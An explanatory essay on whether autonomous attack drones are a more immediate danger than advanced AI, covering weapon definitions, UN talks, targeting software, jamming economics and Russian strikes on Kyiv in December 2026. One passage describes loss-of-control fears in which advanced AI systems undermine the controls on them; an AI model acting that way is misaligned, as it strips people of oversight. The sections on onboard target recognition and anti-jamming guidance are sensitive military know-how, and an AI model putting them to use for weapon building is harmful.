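# Autonomous drones, the drone arms race, and whether they are a more immediate danger than advanced AI

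## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that can pick out a target and attack it without anyone steering it or approving the strike. Small armed drones have changed the war in Ukraine since 2022. Human pilots still fly most of them, but engineers on both sides are shifting more of the pilot's work to onboard software. Some researchers and campaigners expect this to lead to an arms race and serious harm before anyone builds a machine at least as intelligent as people, which is the danger that most of the field of AI safety focuses on. They therefore see autonomous drones as the more immediate problem.

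### The weapons

The argument starts from the first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes these drones as small, cheap, short-range and commercially available. A pilot can scout with one, drop a munition from it, or crash it into a target as a flying bomb. Russian and Ukrainian forces began using them in late 2022. According to the institute's figures, Russia made around two million in 2025 and Ukraine made close to three million.

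An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone is not autonomous, because a person sees the target and chooses it. Terminal guidance falls between the two. It is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a human has marked. Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes the small drones in Ukraine as mostly under direct human control, with software taking over only for the final leg.

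A loitering munition is a single-use armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. With many models, an operator watches the camera feed and chooses the target. Others need no operator to choose it, such as Israel's Harpy, which detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of the targeting a given model does without an operator. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts Russia's Lancet, which is widely used in Ukraine, among the autonomous ones, but says only that it "reportedly" has AI targeting.

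Most drones depend on radio signals for the pilot's commands, the camera picture and their satellite position. Jamming drowns out those signals with a stronger one, and a jammed drone usually flies off course. One way to avoid this is to send the commands through a thin optical fibre that the drone trails behind it; Choussat gives the reach of such drones as up to 40 kilometres. The other is to make all decisions on board, which leaves no link to jam. This second method can also remove the need for a pilot, so jamming, a defence against drones, is cited in the argument as a cause of autonomy.

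*Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines a swarm as robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Each robot runs its own copy of the program, observes the others or exchanges messages with them, and adjusts what it does. Nobody can steer hundreds of them one by one, so a person commands the group. In some designs a central controller gives every robot its task. In others the operator broadcasts a goal and the robots divide the tasks among themselves, sometimes by a kind of vote or auction. UNIDIR sets no minimum size, so three drones that share out targets count as a swarm, but three hundred that fly their routes independently do not.

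In 2020 UNIDIR knew of no military swarm in operation. Ukrainian units have since used AI software from the company Swarmer in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones in each deployment, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Cipher Brief, a security news site.

### What people fear from advanced AI

Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as recognising a tank in a camera picture. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for general AI at the level of the most competent humans, not the average. It suggests that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It also reports wide disagreement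 about timing, with many people now expecting general AI within a decade and a few maintaining that it is already here.

Part of the worry is how quickly AI could improve. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, and the time between general AI and superintelligence could be short. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

The central fear is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for any scenario in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might lose control by gradually handing over decisions until they could no longer take them back, or the systems might undermine the controls on them in pursuit of their own goals.

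Rendall and colleagues connect this fear to competition between governments. Some people believe that the first country to build general AI could dominate the rest, and a government that shares this belief has a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. A rival could still win the race. The race could also lead to war, because governments that cannot measure each other's AI may misjudge their chances or panic at falling behind. Or every side could lose control of the AI it had built.

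A superintelligence would be dangerous because of its capabilities, whereas the software in an attack drone can be quite limited and still kill if someone has given it control of a weapon.

### Where the claim comes from

In 2013, *Near-Term Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned of killer robots, and a commenter objected that "AI risk" ought to mean smarter-than-human AI. Two years later, thousands of AI researchers endorsed the warning by signing the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at a leading international AI conference, and it gathered 34,378 signatures in all. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

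The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets. They thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties among the owner's troops, and noted the usual reply that this makes it easier to go to war, but they did not base their case on either point.

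It rested instead on a forecast of how the weapons would spread. The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly, hard-to-obtain raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and thought it only a matter of time before they reached the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords. They also thought the weapons ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

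In this account, much of the harm comes from buyers who took no part in the race but can get the weapons because it makes them cheap and plentiful. The signatories therefore wanted to stop the race before it began, with "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force, though its details are still disputed. As a precedent, the signatories pointed to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They also warned that AI weapons could turn the public against AI research as a whole.

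The letter does not mention superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute addressed it separately in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The fears listed in the statement range from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The institute has thus campaigned against both dangers, and neither text ranks them.

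The short film *Slaughterbots* brought killer drones to a wider public in 2017. Academic writers later ranked the dangers of autonomous weapons and advanced AI, at least by how soon they might arrive. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argued that the danger from autonomous weapons is nearer because it "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" than the danger from superintelligent AI. Arda (2024) drew a similar distinction when classifying the political risks of AI in *Taxonomy to Regulation*. Arda's list of twelve risks deals mainly with what the paper calls "immediate risks". The list includes an AI arms race, while rogue AI belongs to a separate literature on threats to human existence.

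The 2026 versions of the claim draw on evidence from the battlefield. Vision of Humanity, the website of the think tank behind the Global Peace Index, reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can continue an attack after losing satellite and radio signals, and that Russia's V2U loitering munition identifies targets without an operator. Choussat expects that states, as they compete to get drones past each other's defences, will gradually build a new class of weapon of mass destruction. He thinks swarms of killer drones will eventually be available to everyone, whether in 5, 10 or 15 years.

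A reader commenting on his article calls this "way more of a threat than 'superintelligence'". Choussat does not go that far. He opens the forum copy, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, with a note that "the ceiling of war is much, much higher than autopilot quadcopters". He sees drones as showing how far AI has already raised the floor of war.

### The argument in five premises

These writers do not all make the same case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare drones with superintelligence; the signatories of 2015 did not. Put together, though, their reasoning comes to this:

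1. Cheap drones can already find and attack targets without a pilot.
2. They can spread widely, to small states and armed groups as well as to great powers.
3. Competition pushes states towards more autonomy.
4. The harm could be very large.
5. The danger from advanced AI comes later, or rests on more assumptions.

Therefore autonomous drones are the more immediate danger.

The premise about what drones can do is the only one that is wholly about the present. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* states flatly that lethal AI-guided weapons "are already deployed worldwide". In 2015 the same premise was a prediction. How much the premise claims depends largely on the word "find", because a drone that follows a vehicle the pilot has marked does much less than one that searches a wood for vehicles on its own.

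The premise about spread is part fact and part forecast. Piloted FPV drones are already cheap and plentiful, and the forecast is that drones that can operate without a pilot will become so too.

The premise about competition also combines a claim about the present with a forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a pressure that exists now, in which countries "feel they must rapidly match" another country's new military use of AI. The forecast is that this pressure will lead states to develop weapons with less and less human involvement. The premise also fails to distinguish between two kinds of pressure. One comes from the battlefield, where jamming gives an army a reason to want autonomy whatever its enemy's drones can do. The other comes from a rival's arsenal, and only this one creates an arms race in the strict sense, in which each side builds up because the other does.

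The premise about harm is entirely a forecast. Drones already kill large numbers of soldiers and civilians in Ukraine, but mostly under the control of human pilots, so those deaths alone cannot show what autonomy would add. Writers also have different harms in mind. Choussat means attacks on whole cities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that fighting between opposing AI systems could escalate before any human could step in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect wars to become more frequent even if the weapons spare civilians.

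The comparison with advanced AI is between two forecasts. How many assumptions a danger rests on and how soon it might arrive are separate questions, since even many assumptions could come true quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the premise some support in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control uncertain, and judged that the systems then in use posed no immediate risk of it. But they published in February 2026, and their judgement applies only to the systems in use at the time.

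The argument's comparison between drones and AI depends on this last premise. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years can accept the other premises, consider drones a grave threat, and still reject the conclusion. "Immediate" also refers to how soon the harm comes, not how large it is, so a person could agree that drones will do their damage first and still believe that advanced AI will do far more.

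## What makes a weapon autonomous

### The tasks that count

Almost every modern weapon performs some tasks automatically. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, proposed judging autonomy only by the "critical functions" of finding, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, and most later definitions follow that approach. Software that keeps a drone level in the wind, plans its route and manages its sensors therefore does not make it an autonomous weapon. A drone that flies itself to a point on the map and waits there for a pilot to choose a target is highly automated but not autonomous.

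Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that weapons can perform the critical functions to different degrees. At one extreme, people have already found, checked and approved a single target before they fire. For example, an American HARM missile fired at a particular air-defence radar homes in on that radar's signal, so its seeker improves the aim but doesn't choose the target. At the other extreme, a weapon would do everything that a military staff does now: discover possible targets, weigh the intelligence, check that an attack would be lawful, rank the candidates and strike. Sari considers this unrealistic at present, because even headquarters, which have far more data and computing power than any drone, automate only individual steps of this process.

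Most of the weapons in dispute are somewhere in between. A person chooses a category of target, such as a type of vehicle, and the weapon searches an area for members of it. There is no sharp line between this and homing. If the crew lets a radar-seeking missile search a wider area and accept any radar of a given type, the missile has begun to select its own target.

Even then, people partly select the target, because they write its description and decide where and when to launch. Sari concludes that no autonomous weapon fully automates target selection, and that a definition should depend on which parts of the job people do before launch and which they leave to the machine.

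### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies weapons by a person's role in the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and attacking. With a human "in the loop", someone must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon attacks without anyone's approval and nobody can stop it.

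The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980, shows what "on the loop" can mean in practice. It searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, without operator input. The crew can switch it off, but they have only seconds to do so when a missile is approaching.

Shorthand such as "in the loop" describes a person's position but not what that person knows. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the phrase, which used to imply hands-on remote control, now also covers someone who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. They think the phrase is losing its meaning and that arms makers and militaries use it to reassure the public.

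The same problem arises with software that only recommends targets. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack anything and a person has to act on its suggestions. But an analyst who approved suggestions without checking them would in effect be letting the software choose the targets.

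### Four definitions

The Red Cross and the US defence department define autonomous weapons similarly. For the Red Cross, they are weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. Under the department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". The directive classes weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

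China proposed a much narrower definition in a position paper submitted to the United Nations talks in 2018. It listed five features: the weapon is lethal; it works without human intervention throughout its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills indiscriminately; and it learns from its surroundings, so its abilities can grow beyond what people expected. Under this definition, a drone with a working abort command is not a lethal autonomous weapon. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a government could renounce such weapons and give up very little.

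The most recent definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts possible rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group adopted it by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. It covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". China welcomed the report that contains the definition.

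The delegates argued for two years over which verbs the definition should use. A draft of May 2025 had only "select and engage". Some delegations wanted "identify" back, arguing that recognising a thing and choosing to attack it are separate steps. But each verb joined by "and" gives an army one more task it can leave to a person to keep its weapon outside the definition. Critics warned that having an operator rubber-stamp the machine's proposals might be enough to do this. An earlier draft had tried to close that gap with "identify and/or select". Other delegations feared that broad wording would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. The final text joins all three verbs with "and".

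Under the GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", a clarification that the Red Cross had suggested and that keeps the definition from being narrower. The weapon does not count if the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day of the talks that the group understood a specific group to mean a particular formation that the attackers have identified, not a class of targets within which the system selects what to attack. The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

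In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL:Talk!, Sari finds the new text looser than the earlier drafts. The drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, a phrase that excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network, one drone's camera might spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might classify it, and a second drone might attack it. The next strike might use a different combination, so nobody could say in advance which equipment made up the autonomous weapon.

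The table shows how the four definitions sort some common cases.

| Weapon | Red Cross | US defence department | China (2018) | GGE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, a rudimentary one | No | No | No |
| Harpy, which hunts for radars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FPV drone homing on a target its pilot marked | No | No (semi-autonomous) | No | No |
| Drone searching an area for a class of target | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

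### The hard cases

Landmines are usually not counted as autonomous weapons, though a literal reading of the term might include them, since they kill without anyone deciding on each death. The usual reason for excluding them, which Sari accepts, is that a mine doesn't select its target. It reacts to pressure or movement and can't tell a soldier from a child. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) also has a practical reason to leave mines out, because another protocol of the same convention already regulates them. The comparison still shapes the debate. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", which is the convention's own language for mines. On this view, a drone that attacks whatever matches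 the outline of a human body is comparable to a mine.

Israel's Harpy is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon that has been in service for decades. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars but don't know their exact locations. The Harpy detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile types and dives on a match without anyone confirming the attack. It therefore selects its own targets, but only from the radar types in its library. Radar signals are distinctive, and few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar, but the comparison cannot show who is near the antenna.

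How the FPV drone is classified depends on whether it attacks the target its pilot marked. If a pilot draws a box around a truck on the screen and the software follows that truck after jamming cuts the link, a person has chosen the target, and none of the four definitions covers the drone. But if the truck disappears behind trees and the software picks up a similar truck on the far side, the drone attacks something that nobody chose, even though its pilot meant to use it as a guided weapon.

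A drone sent to search a square of countryside for armoured vehicles clearly meets the Red Cross, American and GGE definitions. A drone that can search on one flight and follow a pilot's mark on the next is harder to classify. The GGE's text appears to support classifying it either way. The main definition depends on capability, and a search mode is a capability even when it is switched off. The exception depends on what the attackers did in a particular attack. A government could argue that its drone was outside the definition on every flight for which a pilot had marked the target.

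### Meaningful human control

The definitions depend on whether a weapon chooses its own targets. Meaningful human control depends on whether the people using the weapon understand what it does, limit it and are accountable for it. An autonomous weapon might pass this test in one setting and fail it in another. When a radar-hunting drone is released against warships for ten minutes over open sea, its crew has a good idea of what it will hit, but they would not if the same drone circled a city all day.

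People exercise part of their control over an autonomous weapon by setting limits before launch. In 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed that states should limit the types of target such weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Limits on area and time matter because conditions can change after the operator checks them. For example, a field that was empty at noon may have a family in it by two. A limit on scale, meaning how many attacks the weapon may make before a person looks again, keeps it from repeating a mistake.

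The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but once it returns to its ordinary route, an attack on it is an attack on civilians, even though it looks the same from above. A tank's status rarely changes. Earlier GGE drafts included the limit on targets, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked the delegates to restore it.

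People can limit a weapon's effects only if testing has shown how it will behave, including in bad light, in smoke or against a vehicle under camouflage netting. The Red Cross therefore emphasized the draft's requirements for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

The last component is the ability to intervene, by calling off an attack or bringing the weapon back. Intervening requires a working link, which is a problem for drones built to withstand jamming. If a drone keeps searching for targets after it loses contact, its operators can no longer intervene, and any remaining control comes from the limits they set beforehand.

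The dispute over whether such limits can be enough is partly legal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The Red Cross suggests that an operator must complete this check before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that this is impossible when the weapon does the searching, because the duty applies to the particular object the weapon will hit. An operator may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape a sensor detects an hour later is a rocket launcher or a lorry. On Sari's reading, the duty continues after launch and the weapon itself has to do some of the checking, so its accuracy matters legally as well as technically.

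Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" object that it is so vague that everyone can agree to it and mean something different. The talks in Geneva support their objection. Drafts of the GGE text included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported, and the final version also requires human judgement and control. Before the group adopted it, Turkey stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia agreed that human control is important but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each government decides what counts as control, almost any weapon could meet the requirement.

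Supporters can answer that the laws of war have always relied on open standards. "Everything feasible" is no more precise than "meaningful", yet judges apply such words to actual cases. The international tribunal that tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence of military targets in the places hit, and found none. An open standard also survives changes in technology that would make a detailed rule obsolete.

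This is a good answer for the limits, because a commander can write down a search area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets, and an investigator can compare them with what happened. It is weaker for judgement, because an operator who thought carefully and one who pressed the button by habit may leave identical records, if they leave any.

### Proving that a weapon chose its own target

The most frequently cited case is the use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, in Libya's civil war. In a report dated 8 March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that during fighting in March 2020, uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapon systems "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without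 a data link between operator and munition, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or identify any attack in which one chose its own target, though many news outlets took its account to describe the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. The "or" in that account leaves open which of the aircraft hit the convoys. The panel also did not explain how it knew what the operators had programmed. STM, the manufacturer, later denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among the munitions that can pick out individual people by facial recognition. The panel's report is good evidence that someone used the drone in Libya, but not that it attacked anyone autonomously.

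The evidence on Russia's V2U is better because Ukraine has captured some of the drones. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that the V2U carries a small computer for running AI software and can search for and select targets without an operator. If that is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross, American and GGE definitions. It doesn't meet China's definition unless it also learns in the field and meets the other conditions. The service belongs to one side in the war and has reasons to stress the threat, though it has wreckage to support its account. The wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but not whether the software or a person chose the target on a given flight.

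This gap between capability and use affects almost every case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey that counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. The same drone may be able to fly under a pilot's control or by itself, depending only on a software setting, and an update can add or remove a mode overnight. The attacks look alike from the ground. An investigator can't infer autonomy from the absence of a radio signal, because a pilot may be controlling the drone through an optical fibre.

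Statements from manufacturers and armies are not reliable evidence of a weapon's autonomy. A manufacturer gains from advertising autonomy to buyers and from denying it after a scandal. An army may exaggerate its drones' independence to frighten the enemy, or play it down to avoid blame. The GGE defines autonomous weapons by capability, which helps a little because an inspector with a captured drone can test what its software does. But to show that a particular death resulted from the machine's choice, an investigator would need a record of what the operator saw and did before the strike. The drone's copy of that record usually burns with it, and the force that launched the drone holds any other copy.

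## How a cheap drone finds and hits a target without a pilot

One premise of the argument is that cheap drones already find and attack targets without a pilot. To attack a truck, a pilot has to fly the drone to the right area, spot the truck, decide that it is a proper target, keep it in view and steer the drone into it. Software can now do most of these jobs, but it does some better than others, and a drone may have software for one job and need a person for the rest.

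The most detailed account of how this works is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It covers the war up to about the end of 2024, so the newest drones can probably do more.

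### Navigating by camera

An army can jam a drone's signals or spoof them, which means sending false signals that the drone processes as real. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that posed as the operators of Russian drones and sent the drones a command to reconnect. The drones dropped their real connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground.

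A drone can use a camera to navigate without satellite signals, because radio jamming does not affect the camera's view of the ground. The onboard computer tracks features such as road junctions from one picture to the next and uses their movement to calculate how far the drone has flown and in which direction. Engineers call this visual odometry. Small errors in each estimate add up, so after a long flight the calculated position may be far from the real one. To correct this, the software compares the camera picture with satellite images and terrain data that the crew loaded before launch. A good match gives the drone's position.

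According to an industry representative interviewed by CSIS, some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by matching pictures in this way. They have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The software has to recognise the scenery below, so the method can fail in fog, in darkness or over a featureless field. A reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because the view from higher up had too few distinct features. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

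A drone can navigate by itself without choosing its own target. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly controls the final approach. People can select a refinery as the target before launch because it doesn't move. One operator told CSIS that before each mission he receives a 15-to-20-page plan with a minute-by-minute schedule and an analysis of the target.

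### Spotting, following and hitting a target

To hit a moving target, a drone needs software that can recognise it. This is usually a neural network, a program that developers train on labelled pictures until it labels new ones correctly. The network marks anything in each camera image that resembles what it has learned, and gives it a label such as "tank" and a score for how strong the match is. The developers decide how high a score must be to count as a detection. Lowering the minimum score makes the drone mistake more harmless things for targets, while raising it makes the drone miss more real ones.

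Ukrainian companies tend to train small neural networks on small, specialised image sets. These networks can run on cheap onboard chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its appearance. CSIS reports that the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, recognises infantry, tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, as well as civilian cars and minivans.

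Once the network has found an object, or a pilot has marked one, the software must find it again in every new video frame. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS. A pilot saw a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck as the software took over. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. If tracking fails, the drone can switch to a similar truck that nobody chose.

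Software's clearest advantage over a pilot is in steering the drone into the target. The pilot's video can arrive two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour moves 35 to 55 metres. Onboard software avoids this delay. It can also steer the drone through the final approach, where pilots often lose control. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so if a pilot locks the drone onto a target from a kilometre away, it can continue towards the target even after the link is lost.

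VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, can follow vehicles at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A drone using it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. If the link between pilot and drone is still working, the pilot can adjust the drone's path to aim for a weak spot.

VGI-9 and the system in the demonstration provide only terminal guidance, but ZIR's developer is working on a drone that would fly, detect targets and attack them by itself while searching a set zone without communication. The Fourth Law hopes that a pilot will eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

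### Deciding whether to attack

Recognising a truck is much easier than knowing whether attacking it is lawful, which depends on whose truck it is, who is inside and what they are doing. A picture often doesn't show any of this.

Even people struggle to tell friend from foe in this war, because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and each has captured vehicles from the other. Crews paint identifying marks on their vehicles, but mud can cover a mark and an enemy can copy it. A pilot can also ask where friendly units are, or remember which direction a vehicle came from. A drone that has lost its link can use only its sensors and the information its crew loaded before launch.

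Both sides also put out decoys, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing problems for target recognition, but says AI can recognize some that fool the human eye. A network trained on last month's decoys may do better than a tired soldier until the enemy builds a new kind. CSIS says developers must keep retraining their networks on new images. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make recognition harder, as do cities, where even well-trained operators with sophisticated sensors often get confused.

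An attack on a decoy wastes a drone, but an attack on a civilian vehicle can kill the people in it. How often software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones depends on what is in the area as well as on how accurate the software is. Suppose a district contains 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, and the software labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten of the military trucks and about 50 of the civilian ones, so about five in every six flagged trucks will be civilian. On a stretch of front with 10 military trucks and one civilian truck, the same software would rarely flag the civilian one. A system's good record at the front is therefore poor evidence that it would be safe in a city.

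Surrender may be the hardest case. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A network trained only to find infantry will give the same label to a soldier aiming a rifle and to one with raised hands. Developers could train it to recognise raised hands, but people also surrender by waving a cloth, dropping a weapon or lying still, and a soldier lying still may instead be taking cover. The problem grows as drones replace troops, because a soldier may have only a drone to surrender to. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw drones but no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until he surrendered.

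### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

Armies pay for onboard guidance because it can lower the cost of each hit. If a hypothetical $500 drone hits its target once in five tries, each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $500 guidance module would double the drone's price to $1,000, so the module would save money only if the guided drone hit more than 40% of the time.

If jamming cuts the plain drone's hit rate to 5%, each of its hits costs $10,000. The module then saves money if the guided drone hits more than 10% of the time. If the guided drone hits 30% of the time with or without jamming, each of its hits costs about $3,300. That is more than the plain drone's $2,500 without jamming, but only about a third of its $10,000 under jamming.

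In general, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it raises the drone's price. Jamming doesn't change the required factor, but it lowers the hit rate the module has to improve on, and doubling a rate of 5% is much easier than doubling a rate of 20%. A cheaper module also lowers the required hit rate, as the table shows.

| Plain drone's hit rate | Its cost per hit | Break-even hit rate with a $500 module | Break-even hit rate with a $100 module |
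|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no jamming) | $2,500 | 40% | 24% |
| 5% (jamming) | $10,000 | 10% | 6% |

The calculation supports terminal guidance just as much as full autonomy. Letting the software choose the target adds a benefit mainly when jamming cuts the link before the pilot can see a target, or when an army has more drones than people to fly them.

### Hit rates and prices in Ukraine

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from "around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent". CSIS also says one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, which roughly matches those rates.

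The Fourth Law's module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs around $50 to $100. Adding a $100 module to the example's $500 drone would cut the cost per hit from about $3,300 to under $900 if it raised the hit rate from 15% to 70%. Even if the 70% figure were exaggerated and the true rate were half that, each hit would cost about $1,700, or about half the cost without the module.

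The figures are probably somewhat exaggerated, since they come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed sell guidance systems. CSIS also describes the gain as "three to four times", which fits a rise from 20% but not one from 10%, which would be at least sevenfold. A hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target can count as a success, though it may not destroy the target.

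Guidance also helps skilled pilots less than novices, because skilled pilots may already hit half the time. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The module is therefore useful partly because it replaces months of practice.

These rates do not apply to other kinds of drone. The Financial Times put the average hit rate of Russia's long-range drones at around 15% in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT: Russia triples drone strike success*. Ukraine shoots down most of those drones, so the figure reflects Ukrainian air defences as well as Russian guidance.

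### The strikes on Kyiv in December 2026

The drones that struck Kyiv at the start of December 2026 were much larger than FPV drones. They were jet-powered versions of the Geran, Russia's copy of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which flies long distances and crashes into its target. In September, Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) described them as much faster than the older propeller-driven models. By then Russia was already attacking Kyiv in waves throughout the day as well as at night. Russia has launched thousands of the newest models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, since late summer, according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

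Daytime attacks on 1 and 2 December killed at least 15 people in Kyiv and injured more than 120, according to *Russia bombards Kyiv with drones on third day of terror* (Rannou, 2026). On 2 December alone, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, according to *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera, the German embassy and 37 vehicles. The mayor, Vitali Klitschko, counted nine dead and 47 injured. A Ukrainian news digest, *Київ оголосив 4 грудня День жалоби через масовані атаки 2–3 грудня* (h.ua, 2026), later put the injured at 65 and said the dead included a 16-year-old girl.

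Russian attacks across Ukraine killed 24 people that day, according to *Russia's strikes on Ukraine killed 24 in a single day* (Zoria, 2026). Drones did not cause all of those deaths, since a cruise missile killed six people at a bus station in Kharkiv, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report of 3 December.

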